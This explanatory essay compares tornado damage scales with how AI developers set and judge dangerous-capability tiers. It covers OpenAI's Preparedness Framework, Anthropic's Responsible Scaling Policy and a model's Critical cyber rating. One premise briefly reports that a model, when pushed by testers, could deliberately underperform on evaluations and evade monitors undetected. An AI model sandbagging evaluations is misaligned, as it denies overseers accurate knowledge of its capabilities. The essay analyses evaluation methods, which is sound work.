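# Rating AI Capability from Indirect Evidence: Lessons from Tornado and Earthquake Intensity Scales

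## Inferring what cannot be measured, and the argument to be tested

An intensity scale grades an event by its effects. Meteorologists rate tornadoes this way because they can rarely get an instrument into the wind. They inspect the damage and infer the wind that caused it. Since 2007, American surveyors have used the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale, which runs from EF0 to EF5. It replaced a simpler scale that the meteorologist T. Theodore Fujita introduced in 1971. Seismologists graded earthquakes by their effects before they had instruments, and they partly still do.

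Companies that build advanced AI models, and the regulators who oversee them, face what looks like a similar problem. They need to know whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, but no instrument measures that ability directly. So they infer it from tests, trials, expert judgement and the occasional incident, and sort models into tiers. Whether these tiers can have the same standing as tornado ratings depends on several assumptions, which are easier to see with an example of each kind of rating.

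### One tornado, two ratings

Late on the evening of 20 June 2025, a tornado crossed the countryside around Enderlin, North Dakota. It lasted 19 minutes, left a path about 12 miles long and just over a mile wide at its widest, and killed three people. Surveyors from the National Weather Service, the federal agency that issues official tornado ratings, first rated it at the top of EF3, which ends at 165 mph. They found too little damage of the kinds the scale covers to rate it higher (Western News, 2025). The EF scale gives wind speeds for damage to 28 kinds of object, most of them buildings. The tornado's most violent effect was derailing 33 train cars, which the scale does not cover.

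In October the agency raised the rating to EF5, for reasons given in the National Weather Service's *Enderlin Tornado #1 Upgraded to EF-5* (2025). Wind damage experts had estimated the wind needed to tip fully loaded grain hoppers and throw an empty tanker car about 145 metres, and the agency put the peak at more than 210 mph. The experts could draw on a 2024 study led by Connell Miller of Western University in Ontario, which found that throwing a large, compact object more than 50 metres generally takes EF5 winds. Surveyors also re-examined a farmstead where the storm had swept the foundation clean. They limited the rating at that spot because the building lacked proper anchoring and a weaker wind could have swept it away.

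Between June and October, a new reading of the same evidence about that night's wind changed the storm's rating by two categories.

### One AI model and its release

OpenAI faced a comparable question in the summer of 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, a rulebook for dangerous capabilities, defines High and Critical levels for cybersecurity. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also counts if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a broad goal.

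On 7 August OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the threshold. The evidence included a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on those, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both.

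Extending those results to "many hardened real-world critical systems" still requires an inference. OpenAI made it by considering the results together, much as the surveyors combined the evidence from rail cars, trees and a farmstead.

A tornado is rated after it has passed, whereas Astra's rating affected how OpenAI developed and released the model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules and tested its safeguards further. When it released the model on 3 September, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

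### Why surveyors read damage

Tornadoes in the United States are small, brief and widely scattered. In *Tornado Intensity Estimation*, Edwards, LaDue and colleagues (2013) estimate that they cover roughly 1,000 square kilometres of ground a year, out of nearly nine million in the contiguous states. At that rate, a tornado hits an average spot about once every nine thousand years, and a weather station there has to survive to record it. One station in Oklahoma did not survive a 2011 tornado, which threw a trailer at it. Edwards, LaDue and colleagues count 31 direct observations between 1894 and 2011. Mobile radars had sampled about a hundred more tornadoes near the ground, but the country records over a thousand tornadoes a year. Radar also typically cannot sample the air close to the surface, where the houses are, according to Lombardo, Brown and colleagues in *Estimating Wind Speeds in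 Tornadoes and other Windstorms*.

Surveyors instead rate a tornado from the damage it leaves. The surveyor picks something in the tornado's path that matches one of the scale's 28 damage indicators, such as a family house or a hardwood tree, and then chooses a degree of damage from a list that typically runs from first visible damage to complete destruction. Each degree has an expected wind speed with a lower and an upper bound, and the surveyor adjusts the estimate within those bounds according to whether that particular house or tree seems stronger or weaker than usual. After repeating this for several structures, the surveyor rates the tornado by the highest estimated wind speed anywhere along its path. Because the result is in miles per hour, readers can easily forget that it was inferred from damage, and the National Weather Service reminds them that these are "wind estimates (not measurements)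 based on damage".

### Dangerous capabilities, thresholds and tiers

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could lead to large-scale harm, either because a person misuses the model or because the model acts without authorisation. Examples include carrying out cyberattacks and helping with biological weapons. The term covers what the model could do with the right tools and access, even if people mostly use it for harmless tasks.

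A capability threshold is a stated level of such ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Developers set thresholds to keep risks "within acceptable levels", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), an industry survey. A tier is the band between two thresholds. The tier a company assigns to a model determines its safeguards, so the company need not argue about them from scratch, but this makes it very important to assign the right tier.

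An AI model near the boundary between two levels can be hard to rate, just as a tornado can be when its damage falls between EF3 and EF4. In June 2026, Anthropic rated its model Mythos 5 on a scale for chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had reached "CB-1", which concerns known weapons, but not "CB-2", which concerns novel ones, and said this was a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

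### What kind of number a rating is

A scale is meant to track an underlying quantity that its users usually cannot observe. For the EF scale, that quantity is wind speed near the ground. For an AI tier, it would be what the model can do. An indicator is something observable whose state is evidence of that quantity, such as a house in the tornado's path or a test given to the model.

Ratings also differ in how much information their numbers carry. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified scales on this basis in 1946, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the usual examples. An ordinal scale represents only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences in the quantity measured.

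Ordinal and interval scales differ in how freely you can relabel them without losing information. You can relabel an ordinal scale with any function f that keeps the order, so that f(x) > f(y) whenever x > y. With an interval scale, you can change only the unit and zero point, using f(x) = ax + b with a positive. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit uses a = 9/5 and b = 32.

EF categories are ordinal. EF1 covers 86 to 110 mph, EF4 covers 166 to 200 mph, and EF5 has no upper limit, so going up one category means a different increase in wind speed at different points on the scale. But each category is a range of wind speeds, and wind speed has equal units. OpenAI's High and Critical levels have no such unit, so numbering them 1 and 2 would convey the same information as numbering them 1 and 50. An order is enough for a rule such as "at Critical, restrict access", but not for averaging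 ratings or showing that models are improving faster than they used to.

### Cause, harm done and risk of harm

People use "severity scale" for three kinds of rating. A scale may rate a cause, such as how hard the wind blew or how able a model is. It may rate the harm done, such as deaths, wrecked homes and money lost. Or it may rate the risk of future harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. These ratings can differ widely. A violent tornado over empty grassland may harm no one, while a mediocre hacking tool can do a lot of damage in a hospital with no defences. The EF scale can be mistaken for a rating of harm because it rates the cause, using the harm as evidence.

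AI has ratings of all these kinds. OpenAI's cybersecurity levels rate a cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores the harm incidents have done, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* uses a five-level harm scale to help decide when governments should alert one another. For each of 24 AI risks, MIT FutureTech asked experts to forecast harm from 2025 to 2030 by spreading 100 points across five levels.

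A risk rating can change even when a model's ability does not. In the safety report for its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and explained the change by its own greater uncertainty after recent incidents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) would like tiers to take account of who uses a model and in what surroundings. That may well be better policy, but the tiers would then rate risk rather than its cause.

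Several writers have already borrowed from hazard scales. The best known example is the Technological Richter Scale from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes level by level in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The scale runs to 10, with credit cards at a low 7, electricity and the internet at 8, the printing press at 9, and 10 reserved for inventions that begin a new epoch for the planet. It rates an invention's impact on society, good or bad, so it belongs with the ratings of effects, whereas Richter's original scale measures the size of an earthquake at its source. Applied to AI's future, Silver's scale becomes a forecast of effects. Its ratings are also rather imprecise, since Silver put the blockchain in the 7s and Zvi, after polling readers, moved it down to a low 6 at best.

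Two other proposals rate the risk of future harm, and both started from the Torino scale, which astronomers use to grade asteroid threats from 0 to 10 by the chance of impact and the energy it would release. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger proposed six colours from white to purple. The colour depends on the probability of a catastrophe in the next hundred years or, if no one can estimate that, on how much prevention the risk calls for. They rated AI red, nuclear war orange and asteroids green. On Science 2.0, the physicist Tommaso Dorigo sketched a Torino scale for AI threats alone, running from stock-market disruption to misaligned superintelligence. An existential threat scores 10 if its probability exceeds one in ten thousand, and 9 otherwise. Dorigo called the inputs "totally arbitrary" and hoped they would start an argument.

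No published AI scheme appears to build explicitly on the Fujita scale. This is a little surprising, since the scale is used to estimate a cause from its effects, as AI developers are trying to do.

### The argument in six premises

Anyone who wants to justify AI tiers the way meteorologists justify tornado ratings therefore has to construct the argument from how the tornado scale works. Its conclusion would be that a decision-maker can infer a model's ability from a tier, assigned from indicators, roughly as an engineer can infer wind speed from an EF rating. The argument needs six premises, and some would damage it more than others if they were false. If ability does not come in degrees, there is nothing to rate, whereas poor agreement between raters may only mean wider margins of error.

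1. There is an underlying quantity that comes in degrees. Wind speed plainly does. For AI, a model would have to have more or less of some ability, at least to the extent that one can put models in order. If one model is better at attacking browsers and another at attacking power stations, it is not obvious which of them is "higher".

2. Indicators respond to the quantity in a known order. On Fujita's original scale, strengthening wind first peels the surface off a roof, then tears the roof away, then takes some of the walls, and finally levels the house. The AI counterpart is a set of tasks that models come to master in a predictable sequence, so that success at a hard one implies success at the easier ones.

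3. Differences in vulnerability can be corrected for. At Enderlin, surveyors knew that the farmstead lacked proper anchoring and discounted it. Someone who rates a model by the systems it has broken into needs to know how well defended those systems were, and by how much to discount the weak ones.

4. Raters agree closely enough for the decision at hand. The last few words matter. A researcher studying thousands of tornadoes can live with scattered errors of one category, provided that they do not all lean the same way. A company deciding whether to release one model has one rating, and an error of one category could switch the safeguards on or off.

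5. Occasional direct measurement can expose errors of the whole scheme. If every surveyor trusts the same mistaken table of wind speeds, they will agree with each other and all be wrong. Wurman, Kosiba and colleagues (2021), in *Supercell tornadoes are much stronger and wider than damage-based ratings indicate*, could check for this, because they had radar measurements of 120 tornadoes and official ratings for 82 of them. The ratings came out more than one category too low on average. An AI scheme would need something to play the part of the radar.

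6. The thing rated does not adapt to the rating. A tornado has no stake in whether it gets an EF3 or an EF5. AI developers do have a stake, and they can train on the tests or on material close to them. The model may adapt too. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught.

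## How the Fujita scale was built and revised

When Fujita published his tornado scale in 1971, nobody had measured the wind speed at a house while a tornado destroyed it. He used his judgement to match a curve of wind speeds to a set of damage descriptions. Most arguments about the scale since then have been about that match.

### Fujita's curve

The curve gives the lowest wind speed in each category:

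v(F) = 6.302 (F + 2)^(3/2)

Here F is the category and v is the wind speed in metres per second. The formula uses no data on building damage. F = 1 gives 32.7 m/s, or 73 mph, which is about where hurricane force begins on the Beaufort wind scale. F = 12 gives 330 m/s, roughly the speed of sound. Fujita wanted one scale to cover that range. He used only the lowest six bands, F0 to F5, for tornadoes because he thought the higher speeds unrealistic, as Marshall, Brown-Giammanco and colleagues explain in *On the Current Revision of the Enhanced Fujita (EF) Scale*. The bands get wider as the category rises, from 33 mph wide at F0 to 58 mph wide at F5.

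Fujita's scale brings in buildings through its damage descriptions, which Edwards, LaDue and colleagues reprint in *The Enhanced Fujita Scale*. At F2 (113 to 157 mph) the wind tears roofs off frame houses and overturns boxcars. At F3 well-built houses lose their roofs and some walls, and trains overturn. At F4 the wind levels well-built houses. At F5 (261 to 318 mph) it carries strong frame houses off their foundations and throws car-sized objects more than 100 metres. Fujita's scale therefore covered damage to rail cars like those at Enderlin, but the later revision left rail cars out.

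Fujita called the scale's wind speeds experimental and expected engineers to calibrate them. The National Weather Service adopted the scale in the late 1970s anyway. Fujita's group in Chicago and the government's storm forecasters also rated older tornadoes from written accounts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for some of this work to learn the wind risk to power stations, and businesses later used the record to set insurance rates and design requirements. Tens of thousands of tornadoes were therefore given F numbers while the corresponding wind speeds remained uncalibrated. The Storm Prediction Center, the branch of the Weather Service that keeps the tornado record, has described the precise speeds as "actually guesses", as quoted in the International Association of Wind Engineers' *International Approaches to Tornado Damage and Intensity Classification* (2017).

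### The engineers' objection

In 1977, the engineers Minor, McDonald and Mehta checked Fujita's wind speeds by working out how fast the wind would have to be to break a typical house. They doubted his figures above about 125 mph and thought those for the worst damage were much too high.

The objection became harder to ignore after 27 May 1997, when a tornado struck Jarrell, Texas. It killed 27 people and destroyed about 40 homes, many of which were swept completely off their concrete slabs. The Weather Service rated it F5, which implies winds of at least 261 mph. Phan and Simiu argued in *The Fujita Tornado Intensity Scale* that an F3 wind could have caused all of the damage.

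Phan, a structural engineer at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had joined the survey team that reached the site two days after the storm. The team examined a few of the bare foundations. Builders had nailed the bottom timbers of the walls to the concrete about every 3 feet, and the team saw no anchor bolts or steel straps. A national model code for houses called for half-inch bolts no more than 6 feet apart, but the county had never adopted a building code.

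Phan and Simiu then estimated what wind speeds houses in Jarrell could withstand. The design wind speed for buildings in central Texas is 90 mph. Sound practice adds a safety margin, so a house might bear at most 1.5 to 2 times the load of a 90 mph wind. Wind load grows with the square of wind speed, so the load doubles at 90 × √2, or about 127 mph. Above that speed, one would expect houses to collapse. At about 155 mph, where the load triples, one would expect none to be left standing, especially if they were poorly built. F3 winds start at 158 mph. A house would need a safety margin of 3.1 to 5.5 to survive them, and Phan and Simiu saw no reason to think any house in Jarrell was that strong.

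This shows that F3 winds would have been enough to cause the damage, but the wind could have been stronger, since a slab swept clean at 160 mph looks much like one swept clean at 300 mph. The Jarrell tornado also moved at only 5 to 10 mph, so houses near its centre had about three minutes of tornadic wind, and damage builds up with time. Phan and Simiu had removed a reason for believing that the wind reached 261 mph, but they had no measurement of the actual wind speed.

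Two years later a tornado devastated Moore, Oklahoma. According to the Storm Prediction Center, Jarrell and Moore drew attention to the concern that the scale's wind speeds were too high. Engineers, meteorologists and emergency managers met in Moore to study the weak points of the destroyed houses. Edwards and colleagues note that a mobile radar had measured winds of 302 mph at a height of 32 metres during the Moore storm. Tornadoes can therefore reach Fujita's top speeds, but the engineers objected that a destroyed house is poor evidence that a tornado has done so.

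The other complaint was about construction. In 2002 a tornado in La Plata, Maryland, swept several homes from their foundations, and surveyors at first rated the damage to those homes F5. Marshall, an engineer and meteorologist, then found that the homes had not been anchored and had slid off their split-level foundations as they collapsed. This finding lowered their rating by four categories, from F5 to F1.

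To address this problem, Fujita published a correction in 1992 that sorted buildings into six classes, from weak outbuildings to concrete structures, and adjusted the F rating for each. The correction accounted for the type of building, but it gave surveyors little guidance on differences between houses of the same type.

### What the users asked for

Engineers at Texas Tech University's Wind Science and Engineering Center revised the scale and published the adopted version as *A Recommendation for an Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF-Scale)* (2006). McDonald and Mehta, who had questioned the speeds in 1977, led the project. NIST supported it, and Simiu provided technical oversight. The people in charge therefore started with a fairly firm view of whether the speeds should be raised or lowered.

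In March 2001 the project invited 26 users of the Fujita scale to a forum in Grapevine, Texas. The 23 who came included forecasters, radar researchers, engineers, an insurer and a representative of the Department of Energy. Over a day and a half, they asked for more damage indicators and a proper link between how damage looks and wind speed. They also insisted that the revision preserve the historical record and that no single building decide a tornado's rating.

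Edwards and colleagues report that participants proposed adding vehicles to the scale and keeping Fujita's top speed of 318 mph, but the project did neither. Cars vary so much in weight, build and wind resistance that the same wind may roll one and leave another in place.

The Texas Tech team used its own field experience to propose 28 indicators, including barns, mobile homes, family houses, schools, high-rises, power lines, flagpoles and trees. Each indicator has its own list of degrees of damage, such as three for a flagpole and twelve for a double-wide mobile home. The team then had to assign a wind speed to each degree.

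The team considered calculating the wind speeds by structural analysis, which estimates how much load each part of a building can resist and then finds the wind that exceeds it. It also considered Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer subjects a model building to many randomly varied tornado winds and counts the failures. The team judged both methods too slow and expensive for its budget. It chose expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical estimates from specialists, and adopted the procedure of a 1997 committee on earthquake hazards. Seismologists had already used elicitation for quantities they could not measure directly.

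### Six experts, three rounds

The panel consisted of two meteorologists, two engineers, an architect who specialised in roofs, and Marshall, who counted as both meteorologist and engineer. One of the meteorologists had worked with Fujita for years.

Every expert estimated three wind speeds for each degree of damage. The expected speed was the wind speed that would cause the damage to a normal building, one built to the local code with ordinary workmanship and suitable materials, regularly maintained, and without an obvious weak point. The lower bound was for buildings that fail in weaker winds than expected, and the upper bound was for unusually strong buildings.

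The experts met for a day and a half. On the first day they agreed on the definitions, learned the method, received all the available data and made their first wind speed estimates. The next morning the organisers showed them the tabulated results, which they discussed. They also clarified some of the descriptions, then went home to revise their figures. The organisers averaged the revised figures, ordered the degrees of damage by average expected speed and sent everything out again. Hardly anyone changed anything in this third round, and the averages became the scale's wind speeds.

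The experts still disagreed after the last round, although they made few changes in it. An appendix to the center's first version of the *Recommendation* (2004) lists their individual estimates. For a house that has lost its roof but kept most of its walls, the six expected speeds were 85, 140, 120, 140, 120 and 125 mph. For a house completely destroyed, they ranged from 130 to 200 mph.

The published bounds don't show all of this disagreement, because each bound is an average. The published range for the roofless house is 104 to 142 mph, well above the best estimate of the expert who said 85. The 2004 range for complete destruction was 142 to 198 mph, but one expert's best estimate was below that range and another's was above it. Surveyors use the bounds to judge how far to adjust for a weak or strong house, and the bounds are not a margin of error that covers all the experts' estimates.

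### Keeping the old record

The elicitation gave a wind speed for each kind of damage but no categories. The forum had insisted on preserving the record, so the team needed a way to translate Fujita's category boundaries into the new speeds. If the team had drawn new categories from scratch, an old F3 might have corresponded to a new 2 or a new 4, and someone would have had to re-rate tens of thousands of tornadoes.

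The team recruited a second panel of six people from Weather Service offices, all experienced with the Fujita scale. They worked by post, in a single round, without meeting. For each degree of damage under all 28 indicators, they gave the F rating it would have received on the old scale. The team replaced each rating with the middle wind speed of its F category. Fujita's speeds were averages over the time the wind takes to travel a quarter of a mile, so the team converted them to three-second gusts, the measure the new scale uses. It then averaged the six answers for each degree of damage.

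Every degree of damage now had two wind speeds, one implied by the old scale and one from the first panel. For the roofless house, all six Weather Service raters said F2, which converts to 139.6 mph, while the first panel's average was 122 mph. The team plotted all such pairs and fitted a straight line:

y = 0.6246x + 36.393

Here x is the Fujita speed and y is the new speed, both as three-second gusts in mph. For the roofless house, the line gives 124 mph, very close to the first panel's 122. The match is worse for the completely destroyed house in the 2004 version. All six raters called that F4, or 235.6 mph, which the line converts to 184 mph, but the first panel had estimated 170.

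The team then applied the equation to Fujita's category boundaries. F5 began at a three-second gust of 262 mph, which converts to 200 mph (0.6246 × 262 + 36.393). The team then rounded the results to avoid suggesting more accuracy than they had.

| Category | Fujita's speeds (mph) | As three-second gusts | After the regression | Adopted EF scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40–72 | 45–78 | 65–85 | 65–85 |
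| 1 | 73–112 | 79–117 | 86–109 | 86–110 |
| 2 | 113–157 | 118–161 | 110–137 | 111–135 |
| 3 | 158–206 | 162–209 | 138–167 | 136–165 |
| 4 | 207–260 | 210–261 | 168–199 | 166–200 |
| 5 | 261–318 | 262–317 | 200–234 | over 200 |

The rounding moved the start of EF5 from 200 to 201 mph. The team also dropped the upper limit of 234 mph. Nobody knew the highest wind a tornado could produce, and the team hoped that an open-ended category would stop news media from always quoting the worst case.

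An old F3 could now stay in the archive as an EF3, with only its wind speed changed. The change was large at the top of the scale, where the old F5 began 60 mph higher than the new EF5. The International Association of Wind Engineers calls the claim of continuity "somewhat dubious", because the revision also changed the indicators and the damage descriptions, and because biased use of the old scale was one of the reasons for revising it. For example, if surveyors overrated a tornado in 1975 because they did not check how the houses were anchored, it keeps the same number under the new system.

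### What the R² shows

The line has an R² of 0.91, which means it accounts for 91% of the variation in the first panel's average speeds across the different kinds of damage. The Texas Tech report calls this a very good fit.

This shows that two groups, one giving wind speeds and the other giving F ratings, ranked the damage in much the same order and with roughly proportional gaps. Otherwise, a straight line could not have converted the old categories to the new scale.

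But both sets of numbers are expert judgements, and neither includes a wind speed measured at a damaged building. An error that all the experts shared would not show up in R². If the first panel's speeds were all 30% too low, raising them all by the same proportion would change the slope of the line but not R². Adding 20 mph to each speed would not change R² either. Changes of the form ax + b, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, leave R² the same, so it cannot be used to check whether the scale has the right unit or the right zero.

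The original and revised wind speeds fit a line with an R² of 0.91, yet they differ by more than 60 mph for a completely destroyed house. At least one set must be badly wrong about the wind, and the R² doesn't show which.

The R² also overstates the agreement a little. The team fitted the line to averages, which smooth over differences between individuals. For a hardwood tree stripped of its bark with only stubs of branches left, one Weather Service rater said F1 and another said F5. The damage also ranged from broken twigs to collapsed tower blocks, so a high R² partly reflects the easy judgement that it takes more wind to collapse a tower block than to break twigs.

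The Texas Tech team's report recommends using portable Doppler radar to validate the experts' wind speed estimates, or to replace them where a direct measurement exists. Later researchers compared radar measurements with the ratings and found that the measured winds were generally higher than the ratings implied.

### Rating one house

Suppose a surveyor finds that a tornado has removed the roof structure of a two-storey house but left most of the walls standing. Under the adopted scale, this is damage degree 6 of 10 for one- and two-family residences, with an expected wind speed of 122 mph and bounds of 104 and 142 mph.

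If the house seems ordinary, the surveyor writes down 122 mph. EF2 runs from 111 to 135 mph, so the damage rates EF2.

The surveyor then looks for reasons to adjust the estimate. Roof overhangs of more than 2 feet, which give the wind more to lift, suggest a wind below 122 mph. So do rotted wood or two nails instead of three where each rafter meets the wall. The scale's lower limit for this damage is 104 mph. Metal hurricane clips between roof and wall suggest a stronger wind, up to 142 mph. Because 104 mph falls in EF1 and 142 mph in EF3, the same visible damage can support any of three ratings. The choice depends on details like nails, which may have blown away with the roof.

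The EF scale also improves on the original here. Fujita's F2 description mentions roofs torn off frame houses without further detail. The EF scale requires the surveyor to state which degree of damage the house reached, and then give a wind speed that another person can question. But Marshall and colleagues point out that the 2006 document lets surveyors adjust the wind speed between the bounds while giving them very little information about how much resistance a given feature adds.

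After rating the house, surveyors still have to rate the tornado. Under the 2004 version, they were to weigh several indicators and arrive at an "integrated" rating. Under the 2006 version, they are to use the highest-rated indicator, provided that damage immediately around it was of similar intensity. This condition keeps one badly built house from determining the tornado's rating.

### "Slab swept clean"

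The two versions also differ at the top of the scale for houses. In the June 2004 version, the worst damage listed for a house was "total destruction of entire building", with an expected wind of 170 mph and bounds of 142 and 198 mph. Because EF5 starts above 200 mph, no family house could have produced an EF5 rating under that version.

Revision 2, dated October 2006, changed the last few steps. It dropped the separate step for the inner walls of the top floor and assigned the old figures of 170 mph (142 to 198) to "all walls collapsed". It also added a new final state, the destruction of an engineered or well-constructed residence with the "slab swept clean", at 200 mph (165 to 220). The Weather Service put this version into use in February 2007.

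The report's main text does not explain where the figure of 200 came from. It still describes the same three rounds of elicitation, and the regression equation is unchanged. The second panel's ratings for houses, which the report reprints, still refer to the 2004 wording. So the origin of the most consequential number on the most commonly used indicator is less clear than that of the other numbers.

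A well-built house swept off its slab has an expected wind speed of 200 mph, which is now rated EF4. Before rounding, EF5 began at 200 mph, so the same house would have been rated EF5. To reach EF5 now, a surveyor has to argue that the house was better than well built or find stronger evidence elsewhere. Only four of the 28 indicators include a damage state with an expected wind speed above 200 mph: large shopping malls, mid-rise buildings, high-rises, and institutional buildings such as hospitals. Few tornadoes in open country hit one of these buildings, which helps explain why EF5 ratings became so rare.

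Damage to a house cannot indicate winds above 220 mph. The report acknowledges that the actual wind could have been higher, since the scale has no degree of damage beyond complete destruction. A completely destroyed house therefore gives a minimum estimate of the wind speed, and the scale's upper bound is not a limit on the tornado's winds.

### Later versions

Other countries took the American method and changed the numbers. Canada adopted its own version in 2013, with 31 indicators. Its meteorologists fitted a curve to the Texas Tech data in place of the straight line, which converts a Fujita wind speed of zero to 36 mph. The curve passes through zero and fits the data better. The Canadian scale also starts EF0 at 90 km/h (56 mph), the speed at which Canada issues wind warnings, compared with 65 mph in the United States.

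Japan followed in 2016, with damage indicators suited to Japanese buildings and somewhat higher wind speeds for ratings above EF0. It also defined the wind more carefully, as the steady, straight-line wind that would have done the same damage, so a rating does not describe how the air in the tornado moved.

The European Severe Storms Laboratory, which keeps the continent's tornado database, adopted indicators and degrees of damage but kept Fujita's original speeds because it saw too little scientific evidence for changing them. As of 2017, a rating of 4 therefore meant 166 to 200 mph in the United States and 207 to 260 mph in Europe. The laboratory later developed the International Fujita scale, whose first full version appeared in 2023. It is meant for use across countries with different building styles, and it adds half-steps between some categories.

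In 2017 the International Association of Wind Engineers found that no two of the countries or regions with official surveys or databases used exactly the same classification, although all of them drew on much the same literature. Elicitation and regression can make a scale orderly, but they leave several defensible estimates of wind speed. More measurements at damaged buildings would be the most convincing way to choose between them.

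In the United States, engineers and meteorologists began work in 2014 on a formal standard for estimating tornado winds. It will keep the categories from 0 to 5 and class each building as weaker than typical, typical or stronger than typical, with guidance on how to tell. It will also cover radar, instruments on the ground, patterns of fallen trees, and engineering calculations for individual structures. More than 80 volunteers have worked on it. Every part must pass committee ballots in which the proposer answers each objection, and by mid-2022 some sections were on their fourth revision. Marshall and colleagues expected publication within the decade. LaDue, a member of the committee, has written that the internal ballots could take a couple more years, followed by a period of public comment. In 2025, the surveyors at Enderlin still used the 28 indicators from 2006.

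### Does damage come in a known order?

The second premise of the argument for AI tiers was that indicators respond to the underlying quantity in a known order. For houses, there is a good physical reason to believe this. The roof holds the tops of the walls in place, so once the wind lifts it off, the outer walls of the upper floor fall, followed by the inner walls. When the upper floor goes, the ground-floor walls fall in the same order. A surveyor who finds the ground-floor walls down can therefore be fairly sure that the roof went first.

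The order is much less certain between neighbouring steps. The experts' average estimates were 96 mph for broken windows and 97 mph for the lifting of the roof deck. The organisers sorted the steps by these averages, but individual experts often disagreed with the order. One thought it took 130 mph to break the windows and only 110 mph to lift the roof deck. In the 2004 figures for houses, five of the six experts gave at least one step a lower speed than the step before it. All six, however, gave a much lower speed for the loss of the roof than for total destruction.

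Degree 5, in which a house shifts off its foundation in one piece, does not belong in the sequence. It generally happens only if the house is not securely anchored. The scale lists it there because its expected wind speed is 121 mph, almost the same as for losing the roof, but either can happen without the other.

The published order of damage may be wrong for trees. The scale lists 94 mph for uprooting a hardwood tree and 107 mph for snapping its trunk. Edwards and colleagues cite field evidence that uprooted trees become more common relative to snapped ones as the wind gets stronger, the opposite of what the scale implies. Soil, species and trunk size affect which happens first.

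The premise therefore holds for tornadoes over large steps, and it holds best where engineers can explain why one failure leads to the next. Averaging experts' estimates can put any list of outcomes in order, even a list with no real order. A set of AI tests would need a similar explanation of why a model that passes a hard test must also be able to pass the easier ones, or enough results from different models to show that exceptions are rare.

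## How AI capability thresholds are set and judged today

AI developers write a sentence describing what a dangerous model could do, gather evidence about their own model, and decide whether it fits the description. They have no table that converts a test score into an amount of ability, the way the EF scale converts a missing roof into a wind speed of about 122 mph.

### What the wording leaves open

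For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the High level at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, enough for them to create "known biological or chemical threats". It defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and the baseline for comparison as someone with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, but it does not define "meaningful". If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the danger from each novice would double, but 98 out of 100 would still fail, so two careful people could disagree about whether the model had reached the High level.

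Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is similar but uses "significantly help" instead of "meaningful". The threshold for novel weapons (CB-2) in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more definite, mostly because of its footnotes. The model has to do the work of a world-leading specialist for a team that would otherwise need to recruit one. The team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and there might be a few hundred such specialists. The weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic doesn't specify how reliably the model has to replace the specialist.

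A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, as Astra did, by exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" on its own. "Many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation. A rater who considers how many people use a browser or an operating system might accept one of each as enough, while a rater thinking about banks and power stations might consider that far too few. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, so it has no tier to compare with this one.

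The thresholds for AI research come closest to having a unit of measurement. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed and the doubling is plausibly "substantially attributable" to automated research. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, a normal year brings a 3 × 3 = 9-fold gain. A year at double speed brings two years' progress, a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain.

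One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. So even where both companies use numbers, they set different thresholds and measure from different baselines.

Anthropic has revised its research threshold twice since rewriting the policy in February 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One question was whether the threshold would be met if AI tools sped up research enormously but other obstacles slowed it by as much. In July Anthropic decided that it would not. The threshold therefore depends on the pace of AI development as a whole, and the same model could meet it or not depending on how many chips were available. This makes sense if the worry is runaway progress.

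Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework describes the levels for misuse partly by their consequences. A model reaches one if it helps attackers enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on its tests, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a level.

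Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign define tiers for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The tiers must refer to capabilities and be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The companies decide what the tiers contain.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it complies, has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. It has none yet for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks is easier to address by monitoring models after release. The upper two cyber tiers largely repeat the wording of High and Critical. The cyber tier descriptions contain no quantities, although OpenAI says the system "seeks to quantify model capabilities". Astra has met the Critical definition, which is also the definition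 of the top cyber tier, so OpenAI would need a fourth tier to have one that Astra has not reached.

### Capability, risk and compute

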